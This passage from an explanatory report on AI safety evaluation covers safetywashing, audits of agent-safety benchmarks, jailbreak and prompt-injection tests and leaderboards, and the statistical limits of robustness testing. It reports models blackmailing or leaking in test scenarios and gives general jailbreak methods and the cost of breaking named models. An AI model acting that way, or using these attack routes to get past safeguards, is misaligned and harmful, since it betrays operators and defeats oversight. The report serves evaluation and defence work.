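All these comparisons assume that the safety score measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to check this assumption across many safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination of them that varied most between models. This combination captured about 70% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking by each safety score.

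Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether it recognizes everyday moral considerations. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better safety score and claim progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

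Tests of behavior gave different results from tests of knowledge. Correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance ran from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, also got worse with capability. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

A control test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. An agent needs some capability to follow a limit, and its owner benefits when it gets better at doing so, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when somebody claims that safety work produced the improvement, or expects to learn something from the score that they couldn't learn from a capability test.

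### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They asked whether a developer could rely on a single safety score when choosing a model, and ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine organizations. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, while 18 have scores on all three other benchmarks. The researchers measured capability by combining GPQA with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

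The benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but on R-Judge it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. In an early look at seven models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. This is a reason to distrust any claim about capability and control that rests on a handful of models.

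Wang and colleagues also compared capability with three outcomes outside the four benchmarks: success at customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where a model had a motive for them, and refusal of harmful requests under three published jailbreak templates. In July 2026 they added newer models for the two safety outcomes, which brought the panel to 41 models from 12 organizations.

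| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original panel | Correlation with capability, expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not measured again |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models completed more tasks, but they were not consistently safer. The results for blackmail and leaks give only weak support for control collapse. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44, but its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the correlation for the 19 added models alone was +0.07. For jailbreaks, the expanded panel's correlation has an interval of +0.03 to +0.60, which suggests a modest advantage for more capable models. Wang and colleagues could not establish that either correlation had changed between the panels,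 because the intervals for both changes include zero.

They then looked within organizations. Six had at least four models in the panel:

| Organization | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
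| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Each figure in this table is weak evidence on its own. Even Mistral's −1.00 comes from only four models, which would fall into perfectly reversed order by chance once in 24 times. The mix of positive and negative signs is more informative, because if capability generally weakened or strengthened control, most organizations' figures should have the same sign. Qwen's more capable models resisted jailbreaks better but blackmailed or leaked more often, so the two kinds of safety don't necessarily improve together, even within one organization.

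Safety scores differed widely between organizations. After removing the part of each score that capability predicted, Wang and colleagues estimated that differences between organizations accounted for 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. Among the models with higher capability scores, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and avoidance of blackmail and leaks from 0.01 to 1.00. Three models with nearly the same capability score, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively.

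This is the best available evidence that something other than capability determines how safely a model behaves. It fits the effort explanation but does not prove it, because organizations also differ in training data, methods and what they want their models to do. GPQA and MMLU also measure knowledge more than skill at acting as an agent, so models with equal scores may still differ in relevant abilities.

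The results are evidence against a steady loss of control among the models of 2024 to 2026, but they do not show what would happen with far more capable systems. In one version of the control-collapse argument, a system behaves well only while it is being tested. Such a system would still score well, so correlations between test scores cannot rule this version out.

### Counting only the trials in which a model could break the limit

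If a model can't perform a forbidden act, a simple violation rate makes it look obedient. Suppose the owner tests two models on 100 unapproved invoices, each above $500. To pay one, a model must log in to a supplier's website, fill in a form and confirm a code. The owner then approves the invoices and runs all 100 again to see which ones each model can pay.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
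| Invoices paid without approval | 8 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Invoices paid when approved | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Violations among invoices the model could pay | 8 of 10 (80%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

The weaker model broke the limit on eight of the ten invoices it could pay. It still looks more than twice as obedient by the simple violation rate, which also counts the 90 invoices for which it could not complete the form. If an update let it pay 90 invoices instead of ten and it kept breaking the limit at the same rate, it would make 72 unapproved payments instead of eight.

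The corrected rate of eight out of ten comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The ten invoices are probably also the easiest, so a fairer comparison would use only those that both models can pay. Counting attempts as well as completed payments would also help.

Real benchmarks can also make an incompetent model look safe. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response in only 116 of 300 trials. It resisted the attack in 31.9% of those, compared with 71.0% of valid responses for Gemini-2.5-Flash. If invalid responses count as safe, Llama's score rises to 73.7%, slightly above Gemini's 71.3%. Wang and colleagues also note that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama's first place on that benchmark may be partly due to incompetence.

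Leaving out the invalid trials can also bias the comparison, because weaker models produce more of them. Wang and colleagues therefore report the score under both extreme assumptions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranges from 12.3% to 73.7%, too wide a range to support any firm claim about the model's resistance to injection.

A low rate of successful attacks can result from how a test was run rather than from the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of prompt injection, attacks compromised Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 3.2% of runs, but a spending cap had cut those runs short. The paper warns against treating the figure as evidence of robustness.

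Testers can also avoid the problem by making the task easy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured propensities with simple multiple-choice questions, so that failures would reflect a model's tendencies and not a lack of ability. Two of the three options appealed to opposite tendencies, such as recklessness and excessive caution. The third was irrelevant or clearly worse for either tendency, so a model that often chose it was probably guessing. For the payments agent, an easy test would use a plain invoice for $1,800 and a single payment button.

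### Adjusting for capability and reporting usefulness

Another approach is to compare equally capable models, like the three that avoided blackmail at such different rates. They should be matched on the abilities the task requires. Two models with the same science score may differ in how well they fill in payment forms, so the owner would do better to match them on bookkeeping. To find out whether a safeguard works, a developer can test one model with and without it, which keeps capability the same unless the safeguard itself reduces it.

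When there are many models but few are closely matched in capability, a tester can remove the part of the violation rate that capability predicts. She fits a line through the models' capability scores and violation rates, then measures how far each model's rate is from the line. Suppose the line predicts a violation rate of 10% for a model that scores 70 in bookkeeping. If the model breaks the limit in 16% of trials, its violation rate is six percentage points higher than predicted.

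Wang and colleagues made this adjustment using ranks for both the benchmark scores and the outcomes being compared. After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance across 19 models, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, but the result indicates that they share something that knowledge of science and general facts does not explain.

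If the developers of the most capable models also spend the most on safeguards, adjusting for capability will remove some of the effect of that spending. The adjusted figure is also wrong for deciding whether to use a model, because an owner whose agent breaks its limit in 16% of trials loses the same money whether the trend among models of similar capability predicted 10% or 20%.

Sometimes a better formula makes the adjustment unnecessary. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy, and it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models. A measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

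The score should also be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a system that does nothing breaks no rule. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6%. But under attack it completed only 52.6% of its ordinary work, down from 75.0%. An owner who saw only the compromise rate would not know that a fraudster could disrupt her payments without stealing anything.

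R-Judge's headline score gives a model credit for catching unsafe records but no direct credit for recognizing harmless ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

Losses of usefulness should also be measured relative to how well each model performs without errors. In *AgentPerturb*, errors lowered Kimi-K3's score on one benchmark from 32.0 to 23.0 and GLM-5.2's from 16.0 to 7.1. Both lost about nine points, but that was 28% of Kimi-K3's original score and 56% of GLM-5.2's. *AgentPerturb* therefore divides each loss by the model's score without errors, so that a weak model does not appear robust merely because it had fewer points to lose.

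## How is jailbreak resistance tested, and what have the tests found?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Testers measure resistance by attacking a model and recording how often they succeed, how long it takes or how much it costs. Results vary widely between systems. In July 2026, researchers jailbroke two leading models for less than $300 each by combining mostly well-known techniques, but the same attacks never worked on two others.

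Most jailbreak tests concern help with weapons or cyberattacks, because developers have put the most work into safeguards there. The same methods would also work for testing the payments agent. For example, a dishonest employee might try to persuade the agent to send $1,800 to a friend's company without the owner's approval. This would be a jailbreak because the employee is one of the agent's users, whereas a fraudster who hides text in an invoice is using prompt injection.

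### The parts of a jailbreak test

A tester must define the forbidden behavior, the attacker's access and budget, the judge that decides whether an attack worked, and the baseline, which is how the model behaves when nobody attacks it. For the payments agent, the forbidden behavior is making an unapproved payment above $500. The attacker could be an employee who is allowed to send 20 messages, and the judge could be a program that reads the payment orders. The baseline is how often the agent makes such payments when employees send ordinary requests.

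The forbidden behavior is harder to define when the danger lies in information. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested models with 360 harmful requests. Half make their harmful purpose plain, and the other half mention no purpose but ask for technical details that have almost no legitimate use. The second half matters because an attacker can often turn a forbidden request into an ordinary one by leaving out the reason for it, and a model that answers the ordinary version has not clearly failed. Outside experts rated the technical requests and agreed least about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same facts often have industrial uses.

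Attackers differ in their access, which can range from typing messages to downloading the model's parameters, and in their budget, which may be measured in attempts, hours of work or money. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success against the first model and a 25% chance against the second. Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt is still little reassurance when attackers can keep trying.

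The judge is usually another AI model, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers. Judging is difficult because a model may refuse at first and then give the instructions anyway, or agree and provide nothing useful. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details they had listed in advance. They compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 600 answers. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

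These errors probably make the tested models look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. With a judge that misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. The human judges were experienced in attacking models but were not chemists or biologists, so they assessed whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check, without judging whether it was correct.

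For the baseline, the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and counted the request as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. Grok 4.5 failed on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. The attacks therefore caused nearly all the failures the test later found.

A baseline should also include harmless requests, to catch needless refusals. All 360 of FAR.AI's requests were harmful, so the test could not measure how often a well-defended model refuses legitimate questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under attack, with how reliably it answers harmless ones.

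### Attack success rate, expert time and cost

Testers express jailbreak resistance in three main ways, and a developer who wanted a good score would do something different for each.

| Measure | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks | Blocking attacks that are already known | New attacks, and attackers who adapt when a model refuses |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Leaving no easy way in | Luck, differences in skill, and attacks that a program can find |
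| Cost of a reliable jailbreak | Making working attacks rare and the search for them expensive | Attackers with better or worse tools than the tester's |

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to repeat, since anyone with the same attacks can run them on a new model. But an average can hide the most dangerous weaknesses. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on two models. On the first, every attack works 5% of the time. On the second, five attacks always work and the other 95 never do. Both models have an attack success rate of 5%, but an attacker who finds one of the five reliable attacks on the second model can use it for every request from then on. Expert time and cost avoid this problem because they measure how much time and money it takes to find a jailbreak that works across many requests.

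The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak also reflects adaptation, since the expert learns from each refusal and tries something else. This measure is hard to reproduce, though, because another expert might need twice as long, and one lucky idea can cut the search from a day to ten minutes. Experts are expensive, so testers can seldom repeat the search often enough to average out the luck.

Measuring the cost of a jailbreak puts all models on one scale, but that cost depends on more than the safeguards. Timm and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the price of each one, so if two models have equally strong safeguards, the one with the higher price per query will look more secure. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They therefore use the figures to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

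### What experts found at the UK AI Security Institute

In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems were still nearly as accurate as similarly capable models without safeguards.

Experts testing whether they could get help with biological misuse took 40 times as long to jailbreak one AI system as another released six months earlier. They broke the older system in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability, while the newer one took more than 7 hours and required them to develop a new jailbreak. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison shows that much stronger safeguards were possible, but two systems are too few to show that the whole industry improved that much.

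Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other systems released at about the same time. Protection also varied with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the Institute, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason is that developers often add a separate monitoring model for a single kind of misuse, which leaves other kinds exposed. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without annoying honest users. Paying suppliers, by contrast, is a routine, legitimate task, so a filter cannot block the whole subject and has to check whether the owner approved each payment.

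Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. An attacker can retrain such a model to stop refusing and switch off any monitoring model, and the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some are weak even against people who only send them messages. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, reported success rates of 98% to 100% for low-skill attackers in every domain. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

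In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak a less informative measure of resistance. Experts may take a long time to develop such a technique, but once it exists, the difficulty of producing another jailbreak depends mainly on computing time and on how many attempts the model's developer allows before closing the account.

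### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's July 2026 test is the clearest comparison of leading closed models, because all four faced the same attacks and requests. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random by a program and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

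Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain. If it succeeded on at least four in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. The first round alone took 60,000 attempts per model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
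|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average cost by the number of jailbreaks suggests that the random search had a budget of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit that depends on how many attacks the researchers tried, so a longer search without success would have raised it.

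Of the attacks the expert chose for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random attacks. The price of $278 is what an attacker without any judgment would pay, so somebody with experience could probably spend far less. The expert's attacks succeeded most often in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert did not uncover a new kind of weakness.

Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. After adjusting for the many jailbreaks that were near-copies of one another, they put the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Grok 4.5 is still cheaper to jailbreak, but the claim that both models broke for under $300 holds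 only for the simpler average.

Biology was an exception to the poor results, since neither of the two weaker models had a universal jailbreak there in the cost estimates. This agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that developers defend biology best. However, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) claims that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. An attack can produce some harmful answers without being universal, but readers could easily take the claim to mean that Grok's biological safeguards failed as badly as its others.

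The test conditions differed slightly, although FAR.AI describes them as identical. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting put the two models that resisted the attacks at a disadvantage. A more important limit is that FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance, leaving out those that adapt to the target's responses. Adaptive attacks are often the most effective against strong safeguards.

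FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them. Its comparison of two versions of Grok shows why old results can mislead. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### The same requests with and without an attack

A high failure rate under attack may mean that the attack is effective or that the model was already unsafe. To tell these apart, MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares each model's answers with and without the attack. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Each model received the requests in plain form and again after the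 researchers had rewritten them using known jailbreak techniques. The same judge scored both sets of answers.

The main result is the resilience gap:

Resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Across all models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The largest increases were for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons.

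Pairing also reduces the effect of some judging errors. Maple and colleagues found that their AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. If a judge does this to 5% of safe answers in both conditions, both unsafe rates go up but the gap between them hardly changes. Pairing doesn't help when the judge makes more mistakes on answers to rewritten requests. The researchers left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because of a problem with the judge.

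The gap was much larger in small models than in large ones. The three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights each model equally, the gap for the five larger models must have averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not.

Such a negative gap could reflect real robustness, but Maple and colleagues list other explanations. The model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, the judge may have scored the answers wrongly, or the model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A tester could check the last explanation by rewriting harmless requests in the same way. If the model refused those too, it would be reacting to the form of the message, and the same behavior that improved its score would lead it to refuse honest users who write in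 an unusual style.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in closed models. It tested 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods. The Llama models looked robust to direct requests, but their failure rates rose several-fold or more under attack. The failure rates of some Claude models fell. Rankings based on direct requests are therefore a poor guide to rankings under attack.

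The gap also needs to be read alongside the rate of unsafe answers. A model whose rate rises from 2% to 10% under attack has a gap of eight points. One that goes from 30% to 32% has a gap of only two, but it gives unsafe answers far more often, with or without an attack. The MLCommons figures are averages over eleven attacks, but a real attacker would use the one that works best, so a model with a small average gap could still have a universal jailbreak.

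### How much capability survives a jailbreak

Breaking a safeguard does an attacker little good if the model then gives poor answers. Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks make models less accurate, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Developers could hope that stronger safeguards would force attackers to use more complicated jailbreaks, which would make the answers less useful.

Researchers at Anthropic found that this hope fails for the strongest models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice science tests, mostly on biology. They used these questions in place of dangerous ones because the correct answers are known. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum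 reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

This is partly because 19 of the jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, and a weak model often can't decode the question, so it can't answer it. Performance also fell more on tasks that required more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on a test mostly of remembered facts.

A failed safeguard on a strong model is therefore dangerous for two reasons: the model is more capable to begin with, and it loses a smaller share of that capability when jailbroken. Suppose a weak model normally answers 60% of questions correctly and a strong one 90%. If jailbreaking lowers their scores by the same proportions as it did for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the weak model drops to 40% and the strong one to 83%, and the gap between them grows from 30 points to 43. In the experiment, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all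 five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The best attack, the UK AI Security Institute's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced capability even less, lowering Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with special filters, it got past the filter for 92% to 100% of a small set of 25 harmful requests. FAR.AI's test did not include adaptive attacks of this kind. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not assume that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

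Two models with the same attack success rate can thus pose very different risks. A proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would account for this by rating each jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal is based on the scale that security teams already use to rate software vulnerabilities.

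Jailbreaks may reduce performance more when a model works as an agent. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals fell by an average of 40% on a task that required it to act over several steps. A loss that large could ruin a complicated cyberattack, but it would protect the owner of the payments agent much less, because sending $1,800 takes no more skill than sending $480.

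## What does a passed robustness test prove?

A passed robustness test proves that a particular system withstood a particular set of attacks. Concluding that the system will also keep to its limits in everyday use requires assumptions that the test alone cannot establish. Even if those assumptions hold, passing only puts an upper bound on how often the system is likely to fail. It is much weaker evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who keeps changing the attack until one works.

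### From a test result to a claim about deployment

Suppose a tester runs the payments agent through 3,000 trials and it never pays more than $500 without approval. The owner concludes that it will rarely do so at her firm. Her conclusion needs four premises:

- The trials resemble the invoices and messages that the agent will receive, including those from attackers.
- The tested system is the one that the firm will run.
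- The judge correctly told violations from permitted behavior.
- The behavior that the test counted as a violation is the behavior that would harm the firm.

A clean result puts no upper bound on failures in deployment unless there is a link between the trials and real use, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If every test invoice was in dollars, the agent might still break its limit on every invoice in euros. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the tests differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the link between trials and real use remains mostly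 unchecked.

The tested system often differs from the deployed one. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, switched off the defenses outside the model when they tested Google's Gemini models. This is sensible for studying the model, but customers use a different system. That system may be harder to attack because the product adds filters, or easier because a firm adds its own tools and instructions. The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues covers single text messages to models without tools, so a good score is little evidence about an agent that can send money.

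A simple program can check whether a payment broke the limit, but tests of harmful text usually rely on AI judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on answers produced under attack. This result probably exaggerates the problem, because people labeled only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals, and those are easy to recognize. When a system passes, the violations a judge missed matter more than its false alarms.

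Even a perfect judge can measure the wrong thing. A program that flags every payment above $500 would pass an agent that settles an $800 invoice with two payments below $500. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the deliberately absurd example of a tester who defines unsafe behavior as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and easy to score, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

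### What zero violations in 3,000 trials shows

If the agent breaks its limit with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a convenient estimate of the bound. An agent that makes 20 payments a day makes 7,300 a year, so a violation rate of 0.1% would mean about seven violations a year. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't rule out seven. To bring the bound down to one violation a year, the tester would need about 21,900 clean trials.

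Errors by the judge loosen the bound. If the judge misses a quarter of violations, the bound rises to 0.13%, or nearly ten payments a year.

The bound loosens further when the trials are similar. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one many times, so an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 trials consist of 120 invoices in 25 wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the trials provide as much information as about 882 independent ones. The bound becomes roughly 0.34%, or 25 payments a year.

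The tester must also state what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Users receive individual answers, but nobody can calculate the rate per answer, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers it sampled, five for each prompt, were harmful. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

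An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Real attempts are not independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, so a formula that assumes independence can overstate how much repetition alone helps an attacker.

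### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

The 0.1% bound applies to the average failure rate over the kinds of trials the tester ran, whereas an attacker looks for the exceptions. Suppose one message in a million always makes the agent pay $1,800. A tester who tries 3,000 random messages has a 99.7% chance of missing it. A fraudster may get a hint from each failed attempt about where to look next, and once he finds the message, he can keep using it.

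The best-known evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by automated judges do not explain the result. In one set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% while human attackers together succeeded in all of them, so even an adaptive automated test can miss weaknesses.

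Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not measure how hard each defense was to break. Their results show that the original tests were misleading, but they do not show that every attacker could repeat the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defenses for a small model. It also warns that a defense chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail against an attacker who adapts.

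Newer models are much harder to attack. By the fall of 2026, attacks collected in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger automated attacker and tried to make models take an unrelated, harmless action in 100 scenarios. When three weaker models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted up to 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

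Zero failures in 100 scenarios would normally put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. A better attacker raised the rate to 13% against the same model. The harmless goals may have made the attacks easier, since a model might be more likely to refuse an unexpected payment. But all the attackers had the same goals, so this does not explain the difference in their success rates.

Defenses outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke under an adaptive attack, while a filter in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three doesn't apply to this number, because each attempt in an adaptive campaign builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The better reason to trust such a filter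 is that an attacker's prompts can't change the rules in ordinary code.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against fixed permissions. It reduced the success rate of attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used one weak model and one handwritten attack template. They also warn that the strong results reported for such defenses come mostly from tests with fixed sets of attacks, which also made earlier defenses look secure.

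An attacker can also wait until testing ends, just as a dishonest supplier might send honest invoices until the owner stops checking. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test before approval can rule this out if the attacker behaves normally until approval and keeps access afterward. In a simulated bank, 48 runs passed the test and then continued for four more tasks each. The agent broke security rules in 96 of 192 tasks when the attack was switched on, compared with none of the 191 completed tasks when it was off.

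A stricter test would not help, because there is nothing to find while the attacker is waiting. Singh instead recommends continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw approval. In a further experiment, this reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked. Part of the reduction came from stopping the agent, so it completed only about half its tasks.

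### What jailbreak resistance leaves out

A jailbreak test contains only requests that the model should refuse, so the score is no evidence that the model will obey a legitimate order to stop.

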